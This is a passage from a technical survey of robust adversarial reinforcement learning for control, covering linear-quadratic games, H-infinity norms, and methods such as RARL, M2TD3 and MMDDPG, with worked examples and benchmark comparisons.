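The cost of each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa − wᵀR_w w, where the weights Q, R and R_w are positive definite matrices. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances, so R_w controls their strength, as the size of the uncertainty set does in other formulations. Costs are not discounted, and the adversary picks a new disturbance, such as a gust of wind, at every step. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use this problem to test whether adversarial training is reliable in a case where the solution is already known from control theory. Under standard assumptions, both players have a best strategy that is linear in the state.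 The agent's strategy also guards against nonlinear disturbances, so Cw can represent the error from linearising a nonlinear system.

Their running example has one state variable. With two signs flipped for readability, it is

s′ = 2.7s − 0.45a + 0.15w, with cost s² + a² − 2.07w².

If the agent plays a = ks and the adversary plays w = Ls, every step multiplies the state by m = 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15L. Starting from s = 1, the total cost is

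J(k, L) = (1 + k² − 2.07L²) / (1 − m²),

as long as m lies between −1 and 1. Without a disturbance, this holds for k between 3.78 and 8.22. Near either end of that range the cost and its slope grow without limit, and beyond it the sum diverges. J is therefore smooth only on the set of stabilising controllers, and no single constant L or ℓ covers the whole set.

A controller that stabilises the undisturbed system may still fail against the adversary. At k = 4.6 the undisturbed state shrinks to 63 per cent of its size at each step, but the adversary can hold it constant with L = 2.47. The adversary's cost is then 12.6 per step and the agent's is 22.2. The adversary gains the difference at every step, without end, so the worst-case cost is infinite. At k = 6.6, holding the state constant costs the adversary 49.1 per step and the agent only 44.6, so the adversary would lose by doing it. Zhang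 and colleagues call a controller like the second one robustly stabilising.

This is where the problem meets H-infinity control, the branch of robust control that limits how much a system amplifies disturbances. The H-infinity norm is the largest possible ratio between the size of the agent's costs and the weighted size of the disturbances, when the system starts at rest. A controller is robustly stabilising exactly when this norm is below 1. In the example the norm is

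0.104 √(1 + k²) / (1 − |2.7 − 0.45k|),

which is below 1 for k between 4.95 and 6.66.

| Gain k | H-infinity norm | Cost without disturbance | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1.33 | 36.7 | infinite |
| 5.20 (best without disturbance) | 0.86 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 5.50 (best in the worst case) | 0.75 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| 6.6 | 0.95 | 48.1 | 54.1 |

The robust controller does 0.7 worse in calm conditions and 1.5 better in the worst case. Real systems usually face random noise as well. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) classifies control problems by their disturbances. Noise alone gives the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, a worst-case disturbance of limited average power gives the H-infinity problem, and the two together give what the paper calls adversarially robust control.

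### Why greedy alternation destabilises the system

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which repeatedly improves the adversary while the policy stays fixed, then the policy while the adversary stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues show that this schedule can fail in the linear-quadratic problem, even with exact gradients and even though every stationary point of J is an equilibrium.

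In one failure, k starts at 4.6 and L at 0. The adversary's problem has no solution, so L keeps rising until the system becomes unstable. Reducing the step size to 10⁻¹⁰ delays the instability but does not prevent it.

The other failure starts from k = 6.6, which is robustly stabilising. After 100 updates the adversary has converged to its best response, L = −2.56, and the agent now optimises against that fixed L. The agent's cost per step is (1 + k² − 13.6)s², because the adversary's penalty is subtracted from it. That penalty grows with s², so the agent can lower its total cost by weakening its control and letting the state grow. As k falls towards 2.92, the total cost goes to minus infinity. With that gain, the state would grow by 38 per cent per step even without a disturbance.

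The remedy is a double loop:

1. With the controller fixed, run gradient ascent on L, starting from a stabilising value such as zero, until it reaches the best response.
2. Take one natural gradient step on the controller. The natural gradient here is the ordinary gradient divided by the total squared state, or by the corresponding matrix when there are several state variables.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the first controller is robustly stabilising and the step size is small enough, every later controller is also robustly stabilising. The controllers converge to the global optimum, with an error of order 1/N after N policy steps. The limit on the step size depends on the current controller's worst-case cost matrix, which the inner loop supplies. In the example, taking the largest permitted step each time moves k from 6.6 to 5.78, 5.52 and then 5.496, close to the optimum of 5.4957.

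The step-size limit matters because the worst-case cost stays finite right up to the ends of the robustly stabilising range. It approaches 48.4 at one end and 64.7 at the other, and is infinite just outside. A step that is slightly too long can therefore leave the range from a point where the cost is moderate.

The evidence on other schedules comes only from simulations. Alternating single steps and simultaneous steps both worked from robustly stabilising starting points, but some schedules with several adversary steps per round failed from such points.

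An engineer can check the starting condition. Standard software computes the H-infinity norm from A, B and C, and other methods estimate it from data when the matrices are unknown. If the norm is above 1, Zhang and colleagues first use finite differences to lower it. From k = 4.6 with their step size, this takes about 55 steps. They have no proof that this always works. An engineer also cannot tell from the norm whether the machine is still close to linear in the states where a strong disturbance would push it.

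### Continuous states with a list of simulators

For nonlinear systems, the usual way to handle infinitely many states is to approximate the value function by a weighted sum of features and fit the weights to data. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* why this can fail in the robust case. The robust Bellman operator shrinks the largest error over all states, while the fitting step controls the average squared error. Combining these steps may enlarge errors, so the values can diverge even with linear features.

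An earlier condition rules this out by requiring that no kernel in the uncertainty set makes any transition more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal kernel does. At γ = 0.99, the adversary can therefore raise a transition's probability by only about 1 per cent. Two Gaussian distributions with slightly different means violate the condition for every positive γ, because the ratio of their densities is unbounded in the tails. A later proposal requires the diameter of the uncertainty set to shrink in proportion to 1 − γ.

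Li and colleagues restrict the shape of the set instead. They start from n generating kernels, for example simulators of a supply chain under low, normal and peak demand. In each state the adversary chooses weights and mixes the kernels:

p(s′ | s, a) = w₁(s)P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + wₙ(s)Pₙ(s′ | s, a).

The weights are the same for every action in a state, so the set is s-rectangular and the demand model couples the actions without a hand-made constraint. For a continuous parameter such as wind, one can draw n values from a nominal distribution, which introduces an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

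To evaluate a policy, the method repeats two operations. First, it estimates, for each state and each k, the cost of using kernel Pₖ for one step and the current mixture afterwards. It does this by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of a state towards the observed cost plus the discounted value of the next state. Then the adversary reweights the kernels. If every mixture is allowed, the weight of Pₖ is proportional to the exponential of the suitably scaled sum of its estimates so far. The method computes these weights only in states that the simulation visits, so it needs no table.

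The final answer averages over all the rounds, which cancels random errors. Each round's estimates can therefore be noisy as long as their bias is small, and the number of samples per round grows only logarithmically as the target error ε shrinks. The number of rounds and the total number of samples are both of order ε^(−2), up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues claim the same order for finding a near-optimal policy by approximate policy iteration. This order matches the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. Neither the evaluation proof nor the policy step relies on the refuted guarantee, because the proof applies the performance difference lemma to the adversary and the policy step is not gradient descent on Φ.

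The rate does not depend on the number of states, but the constants depend heavily on the features. With 100 features scaled to length at most 1 and γ = 0.9, one factor in the sample bound is at least 6 × 10¹³. The theorem also covers only errors of at least 8/(1 − γ) times the approximation error of the features. With γ = 0.9 and an approximation error of 0.01, it does not guarantee an error below 0.8, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10.

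A practitioner can inspect the generating kernels and test whether the features are redundant under a given policy. It is much harder to check that the simulated state's dependence on its past decays at a geometric rate under every mixture the adversary may choose. The practitioner cannot determine the approximation error, because it is the largest error over all policies and adversaries.

### Continuous time

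Physical models often come as differential equations. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the state follow

ds/dt = f(t, s, a; ξ),

where the adversary picks the parameter vector ξ once from a compact set. The cost accumulates over a fixed period without discounting, with an extra charge for the final state.

They compute gradients with the adjoint method. A forward simulation gives the path of the state, and a backward pass then computes the costate y(t), the change in remaining cost per unit change in the state at time t. The gradient in ξ is the integral of y(t) · ∂f/∂ξ over the period. For example, suppose a vehicle's speed decays as ds/dt = −ξs from an initial speed of 1, and the cost is half the squared speed after one second. The integral is then −e^(−2ξ), which is the derivative of the cost ½e^(−2ξ).

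The published differential equation for the costate holds the actions fixed while the state varies, but a feedback policy reacts to the state, so implementing the equation as published can give the wrong gradient. For example, if the vehicle also brakes with a = −s, so that ds/dt = −ξs − s, the published method gives a gradient of −0.086 at ξ = 0.5, while the correct value is −0.050. Including the policy's reaction in the costate equation removes the error. The paper's other formula, which follows the effect of ξ forward in time, already includes this reaction.

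For their double-loop method, Veeravalli and colleagues claim linear convergence with exact gradients and a sample complexity of order ε^(−2) up to logarithms. A second method runs a single loop over a distribution of parameters, represented by N copies of the parameters called particles. The claimed error after K steps with exact gradients is of order 1/K, and the claimed sample complexity is of order N²/ε.

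The analysis assumes that the dynamics, costs and policy are smooth and Lipschitz with bounded derivatives, on a compact set that the state never leaves. Veeravalli and colleagues call these assumptions standard and not restrictive. That is fair for a chemical reactor, but a walking robot's foot contacts violate the assumptions. Even when the assumptions hold, the constants can be very large. If the controlled dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1 per second, a small difference in the starting state can grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in ten seconds.

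The paper appeared after the refutation by Kitamura and colleagues and discusses it. Its guarantee combines separate gradient-dominance conditions for the policy and the adversary, a nearly exact inner solution, and a restriction on the mismatch between kernels in successive adversarial updates. The guarantee depends heavily on the mismatch restriction, because in the two-kernel counterexample the policy satisfies gradient dominance against each kernel and the inner problem is trivial to solve exactly, yet the method gets stuck. An engineer can compute derivative bounds for a neural-network model of the dynamics but cannot verify the mismatch restriction in advance, since the mismatch depends on the course of the run. The adversary's condition may also require a rectangular set, and it is not obvious that a single friction coefficient that acts everywhere provides one.

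### What sampling adds

Using simulated runs instead of exact costs introduces two opposite biases. Stopping the search for the worst environment too early understates Φ, while picking the highest of several noisy estimates overstates it. For example, if 20 simulators all have a true cost of 5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the highest estimate averages about 5.37. Rerunning the selected simulator with fresh random numbers removes the second bias but not the first.

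With noisy estimates, the algorithm can also select the wrong kernel, and the gradient may then point the wrong way. In the home-state problem, an agent that takes the first action with probability 0.51 has costs of 2.42 and 2.32 under the two arrangements, with slopes of +4.74 and −4.74. Telling the two costs apart with reasonable confidence takes about 500 runs of each arrangement. If the probability is 0.501, it takes about 50,000.

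Selecting the wrong kernel does limited damage if its cost is within δ of the worst case, because its gradient still satisfies the subgradient inequality up to an error of δ plus the usual curvature term. The wrong sign at 0.51 does little harm because the worst case there is already close to its minimum. Reducing δ requires a better search for the worst-case kernel, since averaging more gradient samples for the same wrong kernel does not change it.

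In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Pang and Jiang show that policy iteration for the linear-quadratic regulator, with no adversary, is inherently robust to small errors in each iteration. For the version with an adversary, *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses an equivalence with risk-sensitive learning, where the agent's objective is an exponential function of its total cost. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight, much as LogSumExp does for a list of kernels.

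### The robust actor-critic

A more basic difficulty with sampling from the real system is that averaging the observed costs measures a policy's value under the kernel that generated them, which is usually not the worst one. Wang and Zou avoid this with their contamination set, where the worst next state is always the one with the highest value, so the learner needs only samples from the nominal kernel and its own value estimates.

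Their method has two parts, a critic that estimates values and an actor that improves the policy. After each observed transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the critic moves its estimate q(s, a) towards

c + γ(1 − R) q(s′, a′) + γR × (the maximum of v over states).

The actor then simulates two sets of trajectories under the nominal kernel, one from the usual starting distribution and the other from the state that currently has the highest value. The robust gradient is the average from the first set plus γR/(1 − γ) times the average from the second. For γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, that multiplier is 0.9, so trajectories from the worst-case state count almost as much as those from the usual start.

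For a finite table of states and the smoothed objective, Wang and Zou prove a sample complexity of order ε^(−7), so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 128. The actor takes on the order of ε^(−3) steps. At each step, the critic must be accurate to order ε², which takes on the order of ε^(−4) samples and outweighs the ε^(−2) trajectories used for the gradient. Much of the total comes from samples used to estimate the values accurately at every step, which Li and colleagues avoid by averaging over rounds.

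The algorithm also runs with neural networks, but the theorem does not cover them, and Wang and Zou say that convergence might need additional conditions. The maximum over states is a weak point because a network may assign far too high a cost to a state that cannot occur, and the formula then uses that cost in every update.

In a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions, with small networks for both parts, the method had a better worst-case result than an ordinary actor-critic. It also beat the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues in a simulated taxi task. An ordinary actor-critic with the discount factor γ(1 − R) would have been a more informative comparison, because that change is enough to find the best policy when policies are unrestricted. The user has to supply R, and cannot learn from the nominal system's data how often the real system will be worse.

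### Learning the dynamics and their error bars

The remaining approach learns a model of the dynamics and keeps track of where that model may be wrong. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, introduces RH-UCRL, an algorithm of this type. Its adversary is fictitious, meaning the learner controls it during training and can choose which disturbances to try.

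From the data so far, the model predicts a next state μ(s, a, w) and an error bar βσ(s, a, w). Many possible dynamics fit within these error bars. RH-UCRL explores policies that might perform well by picking the one that performs best against worst-case disturbances under the most favourable of these dynamics. It then explores attacks by picking the disturbances that do the most damage to that policy under the least favourable dynamics. It runs the policy against those disturbances and updates the model with the resulting data. At the end, it keeps a policy whose pessimistic performance estimate is good.

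The proof needs Lipschitz dynamics and a calibrated model, one whose error bars contain the true next state for all inputs at once with high probability. Let D be the distance between the real path and a path that the model considers possible. One step later,

D′ ≤ (L + 2βL_σ) D + 2βσ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with both players' strategies in place, and L_σ is that of the error bar σ. The first term carries the old gap forward and the second adds the model's new error. After H steps, the early errors have grown by a factor of up to (L + 2βL_σ)^H.

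Regret here is the total shortfall in worst-case performance of the policies chosen during learning. The proof bounds it by adding up gaps of this kind, so the bound contains the Lipschitz constant raised to the power of the episode length. Suppose the new error is 0.001 per step and an episode lasts 100 steps. With a growth factor of 0.9, the gap stays below 0.01. With a factor of 1 it reaches 0.1, and with 1.1 it reaches 138. If model errors shrink like one over the square root of the number of episodes, a gap a thousand times larger takes a million times as many episodes to reduce to the same size. A stabilising controller underneath the learned policy can therefore help more than a better model.

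The paper reports that RH-UCRL outperformed earlier deep robust methods. Its policies also often did better without disturbances than those of non-robust algorithms, which the paper presents as a sign of better exploration. An engineer can test calibration on held-out transitions by counting how often the next state falls inside the error bars. But the theorem requires the error bars to hold everywhere, and the adversary tends to steer the system into regions with few transitions to count. Measured slopes have the same limitation, since the steepest slope in the data is only a lower bound on L.

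## How are neural-network policies trained this way, and what do the tests show?

A neural-network policy computes an action by passing the state through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights, which determine the action in every state. For a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,700 weights.

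Neural-network policies violate two assumptions behind the proofs for finite problems. Gradient dominance relies on changing the action probabilities in one state without affecting the others, but changing a shared weight alters the policy in many states. The safe step size depends on a smoothness constant, and no single constant holds for all weights of a deep network. Even for a chain of three weights without nonlinear functions, w₁w₂w₃, the mixed second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₂ is w₃, which is unbounded. Finite constants can exist while the weights stay bounded, but in practice researchers choose step sizes by trial and error and judge the policy by testing it.

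### An adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks against each other. The method is usually called RARL. At each time step, both networks receive the same state. The policy network sets the robot's motors, while the adversary network applies forces to fixed points on the robot's body. The policy receives the usual reward and the adversary receives minus that reward. Training then proceeds as follows:

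1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary's weights fixed and improve the policy for several updates, using simulator runs in which both networks act.
3. Hold the policy's weights fixed and improve the adversary for several updates in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then discard the adversary.

The updates use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. TRPO's theory assumes a fixed environment, but here each player's environment includes the other player, so it changes every round. Pinto and colleagues give no convergence proof for the pair.

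They compared RARL with TRPO alone on five tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, training 50 policies per task from different random seeds.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | RARL compared with TRPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Centre of the pole | Similar return in normal conditions, better when the mass changes |
| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | Higher and less variable return, better when the mass changes |
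| Swimmer | Centre of the body | Higher and less variable return; mass and friction hardly matter |
| Hopper | Foot | Higher and less variable return, better when the mass changes |
| Walker | Both feet | Higher and less variable return, better when the mass changes |

RARL policies also performed better when Pinto and colleagues changed the friction, and under most combinations when they changed mass and friction together. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the finished policies, and the RARL policies again performed better.

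The improvement in normal conditions is surprising because robust training usually loses some performance there. An unreliable baseline may explain it. Pinto and colleagues note that on hard tasks such as the walker, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produce a stable gait, and the adversary's pushes may have helped the policy escape poor gaits.

The learned attacks made physical sense. When the pendulum's cart was still and the pole was tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and risked running out of track.

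The main setting is the largest force the adversary can apply. Pinto and colleagues relate it to conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst few per cent of cases, and argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller percentage. They give no formula for converting newtons into a percentage, so this is only an analogy. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and at the extreme no policy can do the task.

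### When can a force stand in for mass or friction?

RARL rests on the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Newton's second law shows when this is exact. Suppose a motor lifts a body in the simulator, and the real body is heavier by Δ kilograms. The simulated body moves like the real one if the adversary adds the force

w = −Δ(g + upward acceleration),

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If a hopper's torso weighs 3.5 kilograms in the simulator but 4.5 in reality, the adversary has to push down with 9.8 newtons when the torso is at rest, and with 14.8 newtons when it accelerates upwards at 5 metres per second squared.

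The required force thus depends on the acceleration, which depends on the agent's current action. A RARL adversary observes the state but not the action, and the action is partly random during training, so the adversary can only approximate the effect of the extra mass. It must also push in the right place, but the hopper's adversary acts on the foot, and while the robot is in the air, no force on the foot can make the torso respond to the motors as a heavier torso would.

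A change in the friction under a foot is easier for an adversary to imitate. Suppose the foot presses on the floor with 100 newtons while the leg pushes it backwards with 30. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, the floor can resist up to 50 newtons, so the foot grips. If it is 0.2, the floor can resist only 20, so the foot slides with a net force of 10 newtons. An adversary in the 0.5 simulator can produce the same slide by pulling the foot backwards with another 30 newtons, because the floor then resists only 50 of the total 60.

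It can also pull up on the foot with 60 newtons. This lowers the force on the floor to 40 newtons and the available grip to 20, while the vertical forces still balance. The hopper's adversary learned to do something similar, pushing upwards while the foot was on the ground to reduce friction. Both methods require a high enough force limit. An adversary restricted to 10 newtons cannot make this foot slip, so training against it would not prepare the policy for the slippery floor.

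A force adversary can also produce effects that no fixed mass or friction can, such as a push to the left at one step and to the right at the next. It therefore models wind better than it models a constant but unknown load, for which it may be too strong in some ways and too weak in others.

### An adversary that sets the simulator's parameters

If the uncertainty concerns mass or friction, the adversary can set them directly. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) first tried a neural network as the adversary's model of the dynamics, but the network produced transitions that violate physics, such as a pole whose angle changes while its angular velocity stays at zero. They therefore let the adversary choose a vector φ of physical parameters, which the simulator uses to compute valid motion.

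Their uncertainty set surrounds a reference vector φ₀. It contains every φ for which the squared Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions is at most ε on average, where the average runs over states and actions from a policy that acts at random. Since this distance is hard to compute, they approximate it by the leading term of its Taylor expansion,

½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH(φ − φ₀) ≤ ε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at φ₀. The constant and linear terms vanish because the distance is zero at φ₀ and cannot be negative elsewhere. The set becomes an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where a small parameter change moves the next state a long way.

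Training is a double loop. With the policy fixed, the adversary repeatedly estimates the gradient of the cost in φ and moves towards the point of the ellipsoid where a linear approximation predicts the highest cost. Once φ has nearly settled, the policy improves under that φ by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. The gradient estimate is

g = E[ ξ J(π, φ + ξ) ] / σ²,

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary runs the simulator with slightly perturbed parameters and weights each perturbation by the cost that followed, so nobody has to differentiate the simulator.

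Abdullah and colleagues derive this formula from a second-order Taylor expansion of J in φ, which requires J to be smooth in the physical parameters but not necessarily in the network's weights. In simulators with contacts, J may not be smooth in the physical parameters either. But even where J jumps, the formula gives the exact gradient of a smoothed cost, the average of J over the noise.

The blur, whose width is σ, has to be wide enough for the adversary to detect the jump from its current friction. The puck slides off the table whenever its friction is below 0.204, for a penalty of 1. If the adversary is at a friction of 0.3 and σ = 0.02, the slope is about 0.0002, too small to distinguish from sampling noise. With σ = 0.05, the slope is 1.3, large enough to lead the adversary to the edge.

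The radius ε is hard to interpret. Suppose a block slides in a simulator with time steps of 0.01 seconds. Raising its friction coefficient by 0.72 changes its speed after one step by 0.07 metres per second, so the squared distance between the original and altered next states is 0.005, one of the radii in the paper's half-cheetah tests. Because ε limits the average squared distance over sampled states, the same radius allows a friction change of 2.3 if the block slides in only a tenth of them. An engineer who knows the plausible range of friction would do better to specify that range directly.

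In tests on a pendulum with varying pole length, and on a hopper and a walker with varying torso density, the method kept a high return over a wider range than PPO, TRPO, RARL and a method that perturbs the agent's actions. A larger ε widened the range further. In the hardest test, Abdullah and colleagues varied all 11 parameters of the hopper and all 21 of the half-cheetah, and tested each policy on 1,000 random combinations. Most hopper returns were near 3,000, against about 1,000 for PPO. Most half-cheetah returns were near 4,500, while PPO's were spread almost evenly.

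Abdullah and colleagues argue that gradient search, unlike random sampling, scales to many parameters. Their experiment doesn't test this, because PPO trained only on the reference parameters. They wanted to compare with EPOpt, which trains on the worst few of many sampled environments, but found no public code. They also don't report how many times they trained each method. Testing on 1,000 random combinations measures typical performance rather than the worst case, since the chance that all 11 parameters land in their worst tenth together is one in 100 billion.

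### A critic that takes the parameters as input

Estimating each gradient from fresh simulator runs is slow. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, which reuses old data instead. It extends TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. M2TD3's critic network q(s, a, ω) predicts the cost of taking action a in state s when the simulator's parameters are ω for the whole episode. Each update uses the critic's gradients to adjust the policy to lower the predicted cost and the adversary's ω to raise it.

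Updating both at once avoids a weakness of RARL that Tanabe and colleagues illustrate with a simple function. With costs in place of their rewards, and one choice of constant, it is

f(x, y) = x² − y² − 3xy,

where the policy chooses x and the adversary chooses y. The function is convex in x and concave in y, so its solution at zero should be easy to find. But if each player fully optimises in turn, the policy plays x = 1.5y and the adversary plays y = −1.5x. Starting from x = 1, the policy's next choices are −2.25 and 5.06, and they keep growing. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 instead shrink the distance to the solution by 15 per cent each. RARL stops each phase early, which reduces the problem, but its critic still doesn't know which disturbance produced the data.

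A single ω can get stuck at a local peak, so M2TD3 keeps five candidates. At each update, it trains the policy against only the candidate with the highest predicted cost, and moves only that candidate toward higher predicted cost. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate comes too close to another or has the highest predicted cost in fewer than about 5 per cent of updates. Training episodes use random parameters at first and later concentrate around the candidates, so that the critic is trained on the whole range before it has to be accurate near the worst case.

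In tests on a pendulum with an uncertain pole mass, using more candidates in this search raised the average worst-case return from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten, out of a maximum of 1,000. With five candidates but no rule for replacing rarely chosen ones, the average was 541. On the half-cheetah, the worst friction value switched among about 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training, as it would near a kink in the worst-case cost.

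M2TD3 has no convergence proof. Its adversary follows the critic's gradient in ω, so the critic must be differentiable in ω. A neural-network critic is differentiable almost everywhere, even if the simulator is not. But the network may smooth over a jump in the true value function, so the adversary can settle on the wrong ω. The policy update relies on the deterministic policy gradient theorem, whose standard form requires next-state probabilities that vary smoothly with the action. A contact simulator without added noise does not meet this condition.

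### Comparison with domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws new simulator parameters at random for every training episode and minimises the average cost. It needs the same adjustable simulator as a minimax method but no adversary, so any minimax method should have to beat it. Tanabe and colleagues compared the two approaches on 19 tasks with six simulated robots and one to three uncertain parameters. They trained each method ten times per task, for 2 to 5 million steps. They then tested every policy on a grid with ten values per parameter, ran 30 episodes at each point, and took the lowest average return as the worst case.

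The table gives the worst-case return, then the average return over the grid. Higher is better for both. Plain TD3 was trained on only one reference setting.

| Task and uncertain parameters | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | Plain TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso and leg mass | 4,130 / 5,440 | 1,640 / 6,320 | 1,590 / 2,280 |
| Inverted pendulum, pole mass | 822 / 966 | 318 / 932 | 24 / 734 |
| Walker, friction | 2,830 / 3,700 | 2,190 / 3,590 | 680 / 3,120 |
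| Half-cheetah, friction 0.1 to 4.0 | 3,140 / 3,890 | 3,190 / 5,930 | −340 / 2,790 |
| Half-cheetah, friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 5,270 / 6,000 | 6,760 / 8,110 | 30 / 3,730 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case in 13 of the 19 tasks and domain randomisation in six. For average return, domain randomisation was better in 13 and M2TD3 in six. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. In the worst case, M2TD3 led by more than two standard errors in seven tasks and domain randomisation in one, which leaves 11 undecided. Domain randomisation had a better worst case than plain TD3 in 17 tasks, so randomly varying the training environment is enough to bring much of the benefit.

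M2TD3 does not always find the best worst-case policy. On the half-cheetah with the narrower friction range, domain randomisation found a policy with a better worst case, which M2TD3 could in principle have found because both methods use the same policy network. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that minimax optimisation is less stable than averaging, and that it offers little benefit when performance varies little across the uncertainty set.

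The base learning algorithm mattered about as much as the minimax objective. Tanabe and colleagues also built a version of their method on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. That version beat domain randomisation, which still used TD3, in only seven of the 19 worst cases. Comparing two robust methods therefore means little if one has a better base algorithm.

Some of the comparisons do use the same base algorithm. The DDPG version of M2TD3 had a better worst case than a DDPG version of RARL in all 19 tasks. This does not contradict the results of Pinto and colleagues, because the RARL baseline here chose parameters instead of forces. The DDPG version of M2TD3 also did better in 17 tasks than M3DDPG, whose adversary may choose new parameters at every step and so is stronger than these tasks require. In a separate experiment with adversarial forces, M2TD3 again had a better worst case than RARL,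 M3DDPG and domain randomisation.

These results date from 2022, and newer base algorithms could change the ranking. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers have tended to choose their own tasks, parameter ranges and training budgets. Two public benchmark suites, RRLS and Robust Gymnasium, now provide common tasks.

### Adding noise to the weights

In 2020, Kamalaruban and colleagues proposed training the policy and the adversary with Langevin dynamics, the same noisy gradient steps that can find a worst kernel in a non-rectangular set. The steps change the weights of both networks, so training produces a changing sample of policies instead of a single policy.

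Noise can help the policy leave a trap. In the two-kernel counterexample of Kitamura and colleagues, the policy must cross a ridge about 1.4 higher than the trap to reach the optimum. The typical time to cross grows like exp(1.4/τ), where τ is the temperature. This factor is about a thousand at τ = 0.2 and over a million at τ = 0.1. A higher temperature shortens the wait but also keeps the policy further from the optimum after it crosses.

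Proofs for Langevin dynamics usually require a smooth objective that rises steeply enough far from the origin. A deep network is not smooth enough unless its weights stay bounded, and jumps at contacts cause further problems unless random actions average them out. The proofs also usually assume a fixed objective, but here the opponent keeps changing it.

Kamalaruban and colleagues combined the method with DDPG and an adversary that adds a disturbance to the agent's actions. According to Tanabe and colleagues, the method's worst-case performance in published tests was sometimes lower than that of a non-robust baseline.

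### Dividing the cost by the size of the disturbance

An adversary without a limit can always raise the cost by pushing harder. RARL sets a maximum force. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change the objective instead. In their method, called MMDDPG, the policy minimises and the adversary maximises the ratio

(expected discounted cost) / (expected discounted squared disturbance).

The idea comes from H-infinity control. Lee and Lee simplify the gradients by taking the logarithm of the ratio, which turns it into a difference of logarithms. The policy's gradient is then its usual gradient divided by the current cost, so the ratio changes the size of the policy's steps but not their direction.

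The adversary's incentives change much more. If it makes every disturbance 1 per cent larger, the denominator rises by about 2 per cent, so the ratio rises only if the cost increases by more than that. Suppose a disturbance of size w leads to a cost of 1 + 4w². The ratio is then 4 + 1/w², which is 5 at w = 1 and 104 at w = 0.1, so the adversary does best by making the disturbance as small as possible.

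H-infinity control avoids this because its systems start at rest and incur no cost unless something disturbs them. A robot arm that has to reach a target incurs a cost even without a disturbance. In the example, adding a positive constant to the cost changes the saddle point, although Lee and Lee say that it does not. Without the constant 1, the ratio is 4 for every w, so the adversary gains nothing by keeping w small. Lee and Lee's algorithm also adds random exploration noise to the disturbances during training, so the policy still experiences some disturbances when the adversary adds almost none. Part of any robustness may therefore come from this noise rather than from the adversary.

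The published formula for the adversary's gradient also appears to contain a misprint. It divides the disturbance term by the estimated cost, whereas the loss function divides that term by the estimated size of the disturbance. Code that follows the published formula would make the adversary maximise the cost minus the squared disturbance, which is a different game.

Lee and Lee assume positive costs and give no convergence proof. Their method uses a deterministic policy gradient, as M2TD3 does, so deterministic contacts also violate the smoothness condition. Their two test tasks are Pusher, in which an arm makes contact with an object to push it to a target, and Reacher, in which the arm only has to reach a target point.

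Each method had ten training runs of 100,000 steps. Under random forces that stayed constant during each episode, MMDDPG and RARL did about equally well on Reacher. On Pusher, MMDDPG had the lowest average cost and varied least between runs. It also kept the cost low over a grid of joint-damping and motor-gear values, while the cost of the other methods fluctuated more, especially on Pusher.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tests used random forces instead of a new adversary trained against the finished policy, and the baselines did not include domain randomisation. The RARL baseline also updated both networks at every step, whereas the original RARL trains them in alternating phases. The experiments covered only two tasks and ran for 100,000 steps, compared with 19 tasks and millions of steps in the M2TD3 study.

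### Is the policy robust, or is the adversary weak?

A low cost against the training adversary can mean that the policy is robust, or that the adversary failed to find the conditions that would hurt it. The training record alone cannot distinguish the two. To find out, a tester can freeze the policy and search for its worst environment again, in two independent ways:

1. Run the policy on a grid that covers the whole parameter range, including the corners.
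2. Train new adversaries against the frozen policy from several random starting points, and one more that starts from the final training adversary.
3. Rerun the worst environments from both searches with fresh random numbers, because the highest of many noisy costs is usually too high.
4. Compare the two worst cases with each other and with the cost in the training record.

Apart from sampling error, the true worst-case cost is at least as high as the cost in any environment the tester tries from the set. The higher of the two results is therefore the better estimate, and a disagreement between them indicates what went wrong.

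| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The grid finds a higher cost than the new adversaries | The adversaries stopped at a local peak or on flat ground |
| The new adversaries find a higher cost than the grid | The grid is too coarse |
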